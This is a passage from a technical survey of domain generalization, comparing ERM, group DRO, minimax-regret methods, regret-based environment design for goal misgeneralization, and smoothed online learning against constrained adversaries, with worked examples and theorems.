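| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test domain |
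|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video and audio) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and audio) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where the best method gained more than 8 points. However, choosing the best of eight methods for each task after seeing the test results overstates the gains. The method that did best on the kitchen data in this table scored slightly below ERM on motor faults. The last column shows that training with data from the new domains can remove much of the error there, even if no method can remove it without that data.

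Much larger gains over ERM appear when a method has extra information about the test domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which uses unlabelled examples from the test domain, reports improvements of 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the domains are people who rate the sentiment of sentences and often disagree. ERM on the pooled ratings predicted a person's rating correctly 49.1% of the time. Group DRO had the same accuracy, and invariant risk minimization had 48.1%. Adding each person's demographic profile to the input raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%. For product reviews, adding other reviews by the same person raised ERM's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

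They also prove a lower bound on such gains. Suppose that, given the input and the profile, the most likely label's probability always exceeds the next label's by at least γ, and that the most likely labels for two randomly drawn profiles differ with probability at least ε. Then the lowest attainable error is at least γε/2 higher without profiles than with them.

Pooled ERM clearly does worse here, but that doesn't count against reweighting. Suppose every new domain on the line is either A or B, with a tag that identifies it. A predictor that uses the tag has no avoidable loss, while pooled ERM has a loss of about 1 per round, even though the new domains are exactly the old ones. The theorems compare ERM only with other ways of choosing a single β, so they don't cover a predictor that can use a different β for each domain.

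Zhu and colleagues suggest that pooled ERM is hard to beat on image benchmarks because one classifier is best in every domain. For example, a picture of a dog should be labeled "dog" whether it is a photograph or a sketch. If the same parameters also minimize the training loss in every domain, Theorem 1 gives no reason to prefer ERM on these benchmarks, even though it performs well on them.

### Whether the benchmarks could reveal a better method

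A benchmark can favour ERM because the shortcuts that other methods try to remove still work in its test domains. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually appear on grass in the training photographs and camels on sand. If most cows in the test domain are also on grass, a method that ignores the background loses useful information.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this defect. Their evidence is that most of the leading benchmarks show strong "accuracy on the line", meaning that models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the shifted one. They derive conditions under which a test can reliably reveal reliance on shortcuts, and show that this strong pattern should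 not appear when those conditions hold.

Averages over a whole test set can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for subsets in which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test examples. Because the subsets were selected for this pattern, we can't infer from them how often a user would encounter it, but subsets of that size are hard to dismiss as rare exceptions.

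Both papers weaken DomainBed as evidence that nothing beats ERM, but neither shows that another method would beat ERM on better benchmarks. Colored MNIST does penalize the use of colour as a shortcut. In an experiment in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, the worst-case error on a domain with different colour assignments was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for invariant risk minimization. Invariant risk minimization did much better than ERM but still worse than random guessing, which would have an error of 0.5.

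Even this case does not fully support step 3. The usual Colored MNIST test domain is exactly a weighted combination of the training domains, with weights of 8 and −7, yet other methods beat ERM on it.

### Why reweighted training often ends up at ERM

In a large network, changing the weights on the training data may have almost no effect on the final predictor, whatever the test domain is like. Group DRO's poor results in DomainBed could therefore occur even if new domains are reweightings of old ones.

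Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that importance weighting had less effect as training continued, and eventually no longer improved on ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found something similar for group DRO, whose test performance fell to ERM's level after enough training without regularization. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) cites both findings and offers a proof covering any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples, including group DRO.

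The proof starts with a linear model that predicts θ·x and has more parameters than training examples. With squared error, one step of gradient descent is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ q_i (θ_t·x_i − y_i) x_i

where q_i is the weight on example i and η is the step size. Each step adds some multiple of each input x_i to the parameters. The weights change the multiples but not the directions, so training can reach only points that differ from the starting point by a combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of those points fits every example. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero must end there, and so must ERM.

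The line example shows the difference that extra parameters make. Take one training example from A with outcome 0 and one from B with outcome 2. With a single parameter β, equal weights give β = 1, and putting 99% of the weight on B gives β = 1.98. Now use three parameters: one that applies to every case, one added only in A and one added only in B. The inputs are (1, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 1) for B. Starting from zero, training can reach only parameters of the form (a + b, a, b), and fitting both examples requires

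2a + b = 0 and a + 2b = 2

The only solution is a = −2/3 and b = 4/3. In a new domain, with input (1, 0, 0), the model predicts a + b = 2/3. Putting 99% of the weight on B changes how quickly training reaches this solution, but not the prediction. V-REx would also predict 2/3 if it reached zero training error, because its gradient is also a weighted sum of the domains' gradients.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. If the example weights converge to positive values and the step size is small, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network goes to zero as the width grows. For classification with a linear model and logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, again regardless of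 the example weights.

Regularization can break this equivalence, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularized wide network still gets its training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. When they trained a linear model on six images of digits with a weak penalty, ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the three methods reached different parameters, and the training loss no longer went to zero. This helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization to get a benefit from group DRO.

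The proof assumes linear or extremely wide models and very long training, so it does not show what happens in ordinary networks or when training stops early. Zhai and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the result. More data or a better pretrained starting point changes the final model, and some alternative loss functions make the final classifier depend on the weights.

This argument doesn't involve the test distribution, so reweighted training could fail in this way even if the reweighting model of shift were correct. The result also doesn't confirm that ERM is optimal in the repeated game. ERM is hard to beat in Zhai and colleagues' setting because the competing methods end up with the same predictor, whereas different strategies in the repeated game choose different predictors.

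### How much of the inference survives

The argument is not deductively valid. ERM can have high error even when no other method does better. Other methods can also beat ERM on particular sequences, or with extra information, even when the reweighting model is correct.

A more modest and more convincing argument is that a model in which no method can improve on ERM's rate gives researchers little guidance on what to try instead. This is a good reason to look for other models, but many of them would have the same drawback. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) finds that no method can significantly outperform ERM under covariate shift, when the distances between domains are bounded, or when all domains have the same support. A model that favours another method probably needs more specific assumptions than these.

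High error on a new domain can also count against reweighting directly, without any theorem about ERM. If the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, no predictor's risk on it can exceed that predictor's risk on the worst training domain. At β = 1 the risk is 2 on A and B and 17 on C, so C cannot be a mixture of A and B. Because the two training risks are equal, every combination with negative weights also has a risk of 2, so C cannot be one of those either. In practice, the training-domain risks must be estimated on held-out data, because a large network can have almost no error on its training examples.

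On Colored MNIST, ERM's average error was 12.6% on two training domains of equal size, so its error on the worse one, and on any mixture of the two, was at most 25.2%. Its error on the test domain was 82.9%, which is too high for a mixture but not for a combination with a weight of −7. Comparing errors this way is better evidence for Rosenfeld and colleagues' doubts than ERM's optimality is, and it can separate shifts that mixtures cannot describe from shifts that no permitted reweighting can describe.

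## Regret measured against the best predictor for each domain

A high error on a new domain can rule out the mixture model, but it does not reveal whether a better predictor was available. At β = 1 the risk on C is 17. It would also be 17 on a domain whose outcomes have mean 1 and variance 17, where β = 1 is the best possible guess. Per-domain regret separates these cases by subtracting the lowest risk that any allowed predictor attains on the domain:

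Reg_d(f) = R_d(f) − min_g R_d(g)

At β = 1 it is 16 on C and zero on the noisy domain.

Cumulative regret, the score in the repeated game, compares the learner with the best single predictor for the whole sequence of rounds. Per-domain regret uses the best predictor for each domain instead, and can be computed without a sequence. If domains A and B alternate and the learner always plays β = 1, its cumulative regret is zero after any even number of rounds, because no other fixed predictor does better, but its per-domain regret is 1 on both domains.

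### Noise and avoidable error

Suppose the outcomes in B have variance 4 instead of 1. Minimizing the worst risk, as group DRO does, and minimizing the worst per-domain regret then give different answers:

| Criterion | β | Risk on A | Risk on B | Regret on A | Regret on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst risk (group DRO) | 1.75 | 4.06 | 4.06 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| Worst per-domain regret | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

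Group DRO moves β towards B until the two risks are equal, which triples the avoidable error on A.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows when this effect becomes extreme in linear regression: group DRO returns the best predictor for a single domain if that domain's noise variance is at least as large as that predictor's risk on every other domain. B meets this condition if its noise variance is at least 5, which is the risk of its best predictor, β = 2, on A.

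In practice, some groups are likely to be noisier than others. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which medical tests they received. Outcomes are presumably harder to predict for patients with few informative tests, so those groups could dominate training even if the model had little left to learn about them.

For some purposes, however, worst-case risk is a better criterion than regret. An error harms a patient whether or not anyone could have avoided it, and the worst risk in the table is lower under group DRO (4.06) than under minimax regret (5).

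The maximin answer also depends on the choice of baseline, because the criterion compares every domain with one common reference, such as always guessing zero. On the line it chooses β = 0, because A's mean is zero and no guess improves on the reference there. Subtracting 3 from every outcome before training would change the choice to B's mean, even though the differences between the domains would stay the same. Mo and colleagues show that the minimax-regret answer avoids this problem because it shifts by the same amount as the outcomes.

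### The worst case is still a training domain

Per-domain regret changes the score but not the set of distributions that the adversary may choose. On a mixture with weights λ_d, the regret is

Reg_λ(f) = Σ λ_d R_d(f) − min_g Σ λ_d R_d(g)

The first term is linear in the weights. The second is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, and subtracting it makes the whole expression convex. A convex function on a segment or triangle reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the training domains.

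In the example, the regret on a mixture with weight λ on B is (β − 2λ)². At β = 1, the regret is 1 when λ is 0 or 1, and zero when λ is ½. The best predictor for the even mixture is also a compromise between A and B, so the difference between the two domains counts as noise. The minimax choice for A and B is still β = 1, and the regret on C is still 16.

With negative weights, regret corrects one defect of the risks. Weights of −1.5 on A and 2.5 on B gave a combined risk of (β − 5)² − 14, which no real distribution could have. Subtracting its minimum, −14, leaves (β − 5)², which is exactly the regret on C. But the mirror-image combination has a regret of (β + 3)², so β = 1 still minimizes the worst-case regret.

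When there are several parameters, the guarantee can extend somewhat beyond mixtures of the training domains. Mo and colleagues prove that if the inputs have the same second moments in every domain, the minimax-regret predictor is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid of a fixed shape that contains every domain's best coefficients. With two uncorrelated inputs on the same scale, the ellipsoid is a circle. Suppose the best coefficients are (0, 0) in one training domain and (2, 0) in the other. The circle then has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. A new domain with coefficients (1, 1) lies on the circle, so its regret is 1, no higher than on the training domains. Yet it is not a mixture of the two, since every mixture gives the second input a coefficient of zero. A domain with coefficients (5, 0) lies outside the circle and has a regret of 16.

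### Minimax regret optimization

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) considers a learner with n examples from one training distribution. Each allowed test distribution reweights the training distribution, with a density ratio of at most M. The paper's method, minimax regret optimization (MRO), chooses the predictor that minimizes the largest regret over these test distributions.

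In one of their examples, one distribution is noisy, so minimizing the worst risk selects a predictor with a worst regret of 0.21, although another predictor has a worst regret of only 0.03.

Another of their examples favours worst-case risk. Setting its small constant to 0.01 gives these values:

| Predictor | Risk on P₁ | Risk on P₂ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
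| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

MRO chooses f₂, which is 0.01 better than f₃ on P₁ and 0.5 worse on P₂. Agarwal and Zhang call f₃ arguably the right choice. MRO chooses f₂ because f₁'s perfect score on P₁ sets a baseline that neither f₂ nor f₃ comes near. Agarwal and Zhang warn that overfitting might produce such baselines in real applications.

Their main theorem bounds the regret of the learned predictor on every allowed test distribution. Leaving out terms for the complexity of the predictors and the weights, the bound is

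smallest attainable worst-case regret + O(M/√n)

For squared error and a convex set of predictors, the sampling error falls to order M/n when the smallest attainable worst-case regret is zero. Minimizing worst-case risk does not achieve this faster rate in general, because estimates of a risk vary more from sample to sample than estimates of the difference between two risks.

More data does not reduce the smallest attainable worst-case regret, which is zero if one predictor is best on every allowed distribution but 1 for A and B on the line. The worst-case regret also covers only test distributions within the training support, since the density ratio is bounded. MRO therefore improves on how group DRO scores reweightings, but it is no more useful than group DRO for a domain that no allowed reweighting represents.

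The algorithm resembles group DRO's. It first finds the best predictor for each candidate test distribution, as a baseline. It then repeatedly fits a predictor by weighted ERM and increases the weight on the candidates where that predictor has high regret. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so the method suits a modest number of them.

### A held-out domain in place of a new one

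Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, use regret to imitate the arrival of a new domain. Their model has a representation φ, which turns each input into a list of features, and a predictor that works on those features. For each training domain e, they fit one predictor f₋ₑ to all the other domains and another, fₑ, to e itself. They then compare the two on e:

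Reg_e(φ) = R_e(f₋ₑ ∘ φ) − R_e(fₑ ∘ φ)

Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of the sum of these regrets. The penalty favours features that let a predictor trained on other domains do almost as well on a given domain as one trained on that domain.

A held-out domain need not be a mixture of the others, so this method can reward transfer to distributions that group DRO would exclude. It relies instead on new domains varying in much the same way as the training domains do. In the line example, the final predictor is still ERM's β = 1, because there is no representation to choose. Holding out A gives β = 2 and holding out B gives β = 0, and both regrets are 4 whatever the strength of the penalty.

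The regret penalty is stricter than invariant risk minimization, which requires only that one predictor be optimal in every domain. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the label depends on whether a second input is positive, and the domains differ by a shift in the first input. If the features are the two inputs themselves, a classifier that uses only the second is optimal in both domains, so the features satisfy invariant risk minimization. But a tilted boundary can also separate the classes perfectly in one domain and fail in the other. The regret penalty penalizes these features because training on one domain could produce the tilted boundary.

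Jin and colleagues tested the method on QM9, a dataset of small molecules with 12 properties to predict. They trained on molecules with up to seven atoms and tested on molecules with nine. The basic version used two training domains, molecules with seven atoms and smaller ones. An extended version also used each molecule's scaffold, the core that remains after removing its side chains. Scaffolds make poor domains by themselves: in one toxicity dataset, 75% of the 1,600 scaffolds occur only once. The extended version therefore alters the features so that they carry less information about the scaffold, and adds a regret penalty for the altered examples. Mean absolute errors for four of the properties were:

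| Property | ERM | Invariant risk minimization | Held-out regret | Held-out regret with scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy at 0 K | 67.18 | 67.67 | 60.25 | 51.32 |
| Heat capacity | 5.336 | 5.327 | 4.860 | 3.909 |
| Polarizability | 13.08 | 13.16 | 12.99 | 11.54 |
| Gap between electron energy levels | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

The basic version matched or beat ERM on all 12 properties. The scaffold version made larger gains on eight but was worse than ERM on the other four. In the paper's introduction, the average error is 41.7 for the scaffold version and 52.3 for the best competing method, but this average combines properties with different units, and one property accounts for more than half of it. On three medicinal-chemistry classification datasets, the basic version did about as well as the alternatives.

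### Training on the levels with the highest regret

If a program can generate domains, an adversary can search for those where regret is high. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The domains here are levels, which are configurations of the environment, such as maze layouts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret on a level is the highest expected reward any policy could earn there minus its own expected reward.

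Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can fall well short of optimal on the right one. In this example, the distinguishing levels are mostly the mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

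Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels are at most a fraction ε of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in reward on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others. Its average reward is therefore within ε of the maximum, so training that stops within ε of the maximum may end with this policy.

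By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has an average reward within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels. The proof requires that the policy can observe the level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero, and any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. On the line, the minimum is 1 because a single β cannot depend on the domain.

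The guarantee weakens in a similar way when the agent cannot fully observe the level. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require different routes. A regret of 1 is unavoidable on these mazes, while the regret on ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary presents only the T-shaped mazes and the agent may never learn to solve the others. They propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that the highest-regret levels produce, minimizing the worst regret on the remaining levels, and repeating.

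Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three kinds of maze, each on a 13-by-13 grid:

- In "Cheese in the Corner", the wrong goal is to reach the corner.
- In "Cheese on a Dish", the wrong goal is to reach a dish that usually holds the cheese.
- In "Keys and Chests", only opening chests earns a reward, but the agent may learn to collect more keys than it needs.

The standard method, domain randomization, samples levels from a fixed distribution, much as ERM averages over its training data. It needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid misgeneralization in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. The regret-based methods store levels with high estimated regret and train on them. In the corner mazes, all of them succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. The most flexible, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make new ones. When it could calculate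 regret exactly, it was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

Regret can rarely be computed exactly, because that requires knowing the best attainable reward. When ACCEL estimated that reward from the highest reward seen so far on a level, it did worse than domain randomization in the chest mazes. The agent seldom got a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were too low.

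The researchers also tried adversaries that minimize reward, the counterpart of group DRO. In the corner mazes, typically about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. Such a maze is like a very noisy domain because every policy does badly on it, so its regret is zero.

### Which levels the adversary can generate

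The second theorem takes the worst case over a space of levels that includes every level the agent will meet later. The training process must be able to produce the distinguishing levels, and the reward on them must be correct, but nobody has to know the wrong goal or identify those levels in advance.

The experiments show that this assumption matters. The simpler regret-based method can only replay levels that the training distribution has produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so neither method could find distinguishing levels if the training distribution contained none. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels in the training distribution. A maze generator can easily produce such levels, but a generator for a new hospital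 would have to produce realistic patients with correct diagnoses, without any data from that hospital.

One experiment did test the agent outside the generator's range. In training, the cheese was always in the corner or within a limited region near it, but in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Regret-based training prevented misgeneralization in some of these cases, while domain randomization did poorly for every size of region. The successes depended on how the network generalized from the cheese positions it had seen. The theorem does not explain them, because the adversary could not choose most of the test levels.

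## Adversaries that must draw from constrained distributions

Regret-based training covers only the levels that its adversary can generate, and most of the earlier guarantees cover only reweightings of the training domains. Another approach is to define the adversary without reference to the training domains and study how much freedom it can have before learning becomes impossible. Rosenfeld and colleagues point in this direction by suggesting stochastic adversaries, which choose a distribution but not the input drawn from it.

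In this version of the repeated game, each round involves a single input instead of a whole domain. The adversary chooses a distribution over inputs, an input is drawn at random from it, and the learner predicts a label of 0 or 1 before seeing the true label. Each wrong prediction adds 1 to the learner's loss, so cumulative regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number made by the best single classifier in a fixed class.

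### Binary search against a threshold

A threshold classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 labels every input up to some cutoff θ as 1 and every input above it as 0. Thresholds are easy to learn from independent samples. One rule predicts 1 only for inputs no higher than the highest one so far labelled 1. If a threshold generates the labels, this rule makes a mistake in round t only when the new input is no higher than θ but higher than every earlier input labelled 1. Each of the t inputs is equally likely to be the highest one that doesn't exceed θ, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/t. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 7.5, whatever the distribution.

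An adversary that can choose every input freely defeats this rule and all others. Its first input is 0.5, and it declares whichever label the learner did not predict. If that label is 1, the cutoff must be at least 0.5, and the next input is 0.75. If the label is 0, the next input is 0.25. Each label halves the interval of possible cutoffs but never empties it, so some cutoff fits all the labels even though the learner is wrong every time. A learner that randomizes is still wrong at least half the time on average, because the adversary can declare the label that the learner was less likely to predict.

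Two measures of a class of classifiers capture this difference. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold labels the lower of two inputs 0 and the higher 1. With independent samples, a class with VC dimension d can be learned with regret of order √(dT).

The Littlestone dimension uses a tree of inputs instead of a set. Each input branches to another input for each label. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every path, some classifier in the class fits the labels along that path. A class is learnable against a free adversary only if the dimension is finite, and for thresholds it is infinite, because binary search produces trees of any depth. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*,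 give an example with a finite dimension: the classifiers that assign the label 1 to at most k inputs have Littlestone dimension k. They call classes of this kind "somewhat contrived".

### A limit on concentration

Binary search requires the adversary to hit particular points. A smoothed adversary cannot do so, because a fixed distribution μ, the base measure, limits how much probability it can give to any region A:

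p_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ

Here p_t is the distribution the adversary chooses in round t, and σ is a number between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, a region with a base-measure mass of 0.001 gets a probability of at most 0.01. At σ = 1 the adversary must draw every input from μ, and as σ approaches zero the constraint disappears. The idea comes from the analysis of algorithms, where Spielman and Teng used small random perturbations to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite being very slow in the worst case. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) brought the idea to online learning in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*.

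Suppose μ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1. The learner predicts the label that fits the larger part of the remaining interval of cutoffs, so every mistake at least halves that interval. The first four mistakes can come quickly. After them, the interval is no longer than 0.0625, and the adversary can draw a point from it with a probability of at most 0.625. Each further mistake takes at least about twice as long to force as the one before. In 1,000 rounds the adversary can force about 13 mistakes, compared with 1,000 without the constraint.

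Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that something similar holds for every class with finite VC dimension d. Apart from logarithmic factors in T and a smaller additive term, their bound on regret is

√(dT ln(1/σ))

and they give a nearly matching lower bound. The dependence on σ is very weak. Lowering σ from 0.1 to one in a million raises this expression by a factor of only about 2.4.

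The adversary in their theorem may react to everything that has happened so far, so the proof uses a coupling that represents the adversary's inputs as a selection from a larger set of independent draws. In each round, the coupling draws k candidates from μ and accepts each candidate x with probability σ times the density ratio p_t(x)/μ(x), which never exceeds 1. An accepted candidate has exactly the distribution p_t. The chance that a round yields no accepted candidate is (1 − σ)^k, so with σ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, 140 candidates per round make the chance of any failure less than one in a thousand. The adversary's inputs therefore almost certainly all come from a set of 140,000 independent draws, however it reacts to earlier rounds.

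The learner can then replace the class with a finite list of classifiers such that every member of the class agrees with some classifier on the list except on a region with tiny mass under the base measure. Few of the 140,000 draws fall in such regions. The learner takes a weighted vote among the listed classifiers, giving more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes.

Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022) extended the result to numerical predictions in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*. They also found that a learner needs time of order at least 1/√σ if it must choose a classifier from the class before seeing the input and can search the class only by calling an ERM routine. The regret bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ.

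A density ratio can also be an awkward measure of how far domains differ. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) point out that it may be infinite when the adversary picks a point and nature adds Gaussian noise, and that in high dimensions it may be finite but too large to be useful. For example, suppose the adversary picks a point within distance 1 of the origin in 20 dimensions, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each dimension. Relative to a normal base measure with standard deviation 2 in each dimension, the density ratio can reach about 1.2 million. Block and Polyanskiy therefore limit an average of a function of the ratio instead of its maximum. They show that sublinear regret is still possible under this weaker limit, which permits very high ratios on rare inputs.

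### When the base measure is unknown

The bounds with ln(1/σ) assume that the learner knows μ or can draw samples from it. This is a strong assumption in domain generalization, because μ would have to be a reference population that covers future hospitals as well as past ones.

ERM does not use μ. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, show that ERM's average error still goes to zero if the data are well specified, meaning that one function in the class gives the average outcome at every input in every round. This is covariate shift with a correct model. But ERM's total error can grow as √T in this setting, compared with log T for independent data.

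*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) introduced R-Cover, the first method for arbitrary labels that works without knowing μ. Its regret is of order √(dT/σ), again up to logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a lower bound of the same order, which holds for some class of each VC dimension even if one function in that class generates all the labels. Not knowing μ thus turns a factor of √ln(1/σ) into one of √(1/σ). For the density ratio of 1.2 million, the factor rises from about 4 to about 1,100.

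A slow version of the binary search shows why this happens. Coin tosses made in advance decide the labels, which determine a sequence of K midpoints. The base measure gives half its mass to one familiar input and divides the other half equally among the midpoints. With σ = 0.1, the adversary can draw the current midpoint with probability 5/K in each round, and otherwise it draws the familiar input. It stays with each midpoint for K/5 rounds, so it draws each one once on average.

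In a million rounds, the adversary can work through 2,236 midpoints. It visits about 63% of them at least once, and on the first visit the learner can only guess the label, so the learner makes about 700 mistakes. If the learner knew μ, it would know the positions of all the midpoints in advance, and at most 2,237 labellings would be possible. Each mistake could then rule out half of those remaining, so it would make at most 11 mistakes.

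R-Cover is complicated and was not designed for fast computation. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much simpler method that achieves regret of order d√(T/σ) and calls an ERM routine once per round. The method is a version of follow the perturbed leader in which the noise is a random Gaussian multiple of the classifier's output on each past input. It does not require knowledge of μ, σ or the number of rounds. Its regret is within a factor of √d of the best possible.

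Two papers from November 2026 find much the same increase in regret for other losses. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, study squared error with arbitrary bounded outcomes and prove matching regret bounds of order √(dT(1/σ − 1)) for linear predictors with at least two inputs. With one input, or with σ = 1, regret grows only logarithmically. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study probability forecasts under logarithmic loss and show that the extra regret from not knowing μ is in general unavoidable there too.

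### The families that permit learning

Smoothness is sufficient for learning, but a weaker restriction on the adversary might also be enough. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) lets the adversary choose distributions from any fixed family and determines which families permit learning for every class with finite VC dimension.

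The answer is that one base measure μ must dominate the whole family. More exactly, there must be a function ρ, with ρ(z) going to zero as z does, such that

p(A) ≤ ρ(μ(A))

for every distribution p in the family and every region A. Blanchard and colleagues call this generalized smoothness. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(z) = z/σ. An example that is only smooth in the general sense is the density 1/(2√x) on the interval from 0 to 1. Relative to the uniform distribution its density ratio is unbounded near zero, but no region of length z gets a probability above √z.

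By the theorem, any family of distributions that allows a very weak form of learning also allows a much stronger one. The weak form concerns only noise-free labels and classes of generalized thresholds, which sort the inputs in some order and cut the order at one point. If, for every such class, the learner's average number of mistakes goes to zero, however slowly, then the family is generalized smooth, and every class with finite VC dimension is learnable with arbitrary labels and an explicit bound on regret.

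The proof that domination is necessary gives a procedure for constructing the base measure μ and shows that any failure of the procedure yields a binary search. For a small mass ε, the procedure collects distributions from the family one by one, adding a new one only if it gives some region a mass of at least ε and far more than the distributions already collected give it. If the collection ends, no distribution in the family can give much more than ε to a region where the collected ones have almost no mass. Repeating this for smaller and smaller ε and taking a suitably weighted average of all the collected distributions produces μ.

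If the collection never ends, each new distribution puts mass on a region where the earlier ones put almost none. Removing the overlaps leaves infinitely many disjoint regions, each with mass at least ε/2 under some distribution in the family.

The adversary can order these regions like points on a line by assigning each a different rational number, so that another region always lies between any two. The class consists of all cutoffs in this order. Let ε now be the mass that each region can carry. In each round, the adversary takes the region at the midpoint of the remaining interval, chooses a distribution that gives it a mass of at least ε/2, and assigns it the label that the learner is less likely to predict there. The learner then makes a mistake with probability at least ε/4.

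The rest of the distribution's mass may fall anywhere, including on regions the adversary wants to use later, and so give away information about the cutoff. To prevent this, the adversary shrinks the remaining interval until the chance that any earlier input fell inside it is at most ε/8. That leaves an expected total of at least

εT/8

mistakes, although a single cutoff fits all the labels. The adversary has to know the learner's algorithm but not its actual predictions, so it can fix the sequence of distributions in advance.

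A family that fails the condition does not necessarily lead to high error. If each new domain can place 5% of its cases in a region of its own, the bound guarantees only about 6 mistakes per 1,000 rounds. The learner still cannot bring its error rate down to that of the best classifier.

The proof of the theorem's other direction reduces generalized smoothness to ordinary smoothness. It counts an error on every input whose density ratio to μ exceeds a chosen limit. Generalized smoothness ensures that such inputs appear in only a small share of rounds, and the remaining inputs could have come from an ordinary smoothed adversary. ERM then works if one function in the class generates the labels, R-Cover works for arbitrary labels, and neither requires knowledge of the family.

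### Counting separate regions

Whether a family of distributions is learnable depends on how many separate regions its members can reach. For a given ε, the fragmentation number N(ε) is the largest number of disjoint regions that can each receive probability at least ε from some distribution in the family, possibly a different one for each region. A family is generalized smooth exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε above zero.

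A single distribution can give a mass of 0.05 to at most 20 disjoint regions, so N(0.05) is at most 60 for three hospitals. Including all mixtures of the three doesn't raise this limit, because a mixture can't give a region more mass than the largest mass any one hospital gives it. For a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.1, each region must have a base-measure mass of at least 0.005, so N(0.05) is at most 200. If the supply of hospitals is unlimited and 5% of each hospital's patients are of a kind found nowhere else, N(0.05) is infinite.

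When the learner knows the family, Blanchard and colleagues bound its regret, up to a constant factor, by

√(dT ln(T N(ε))) + εT

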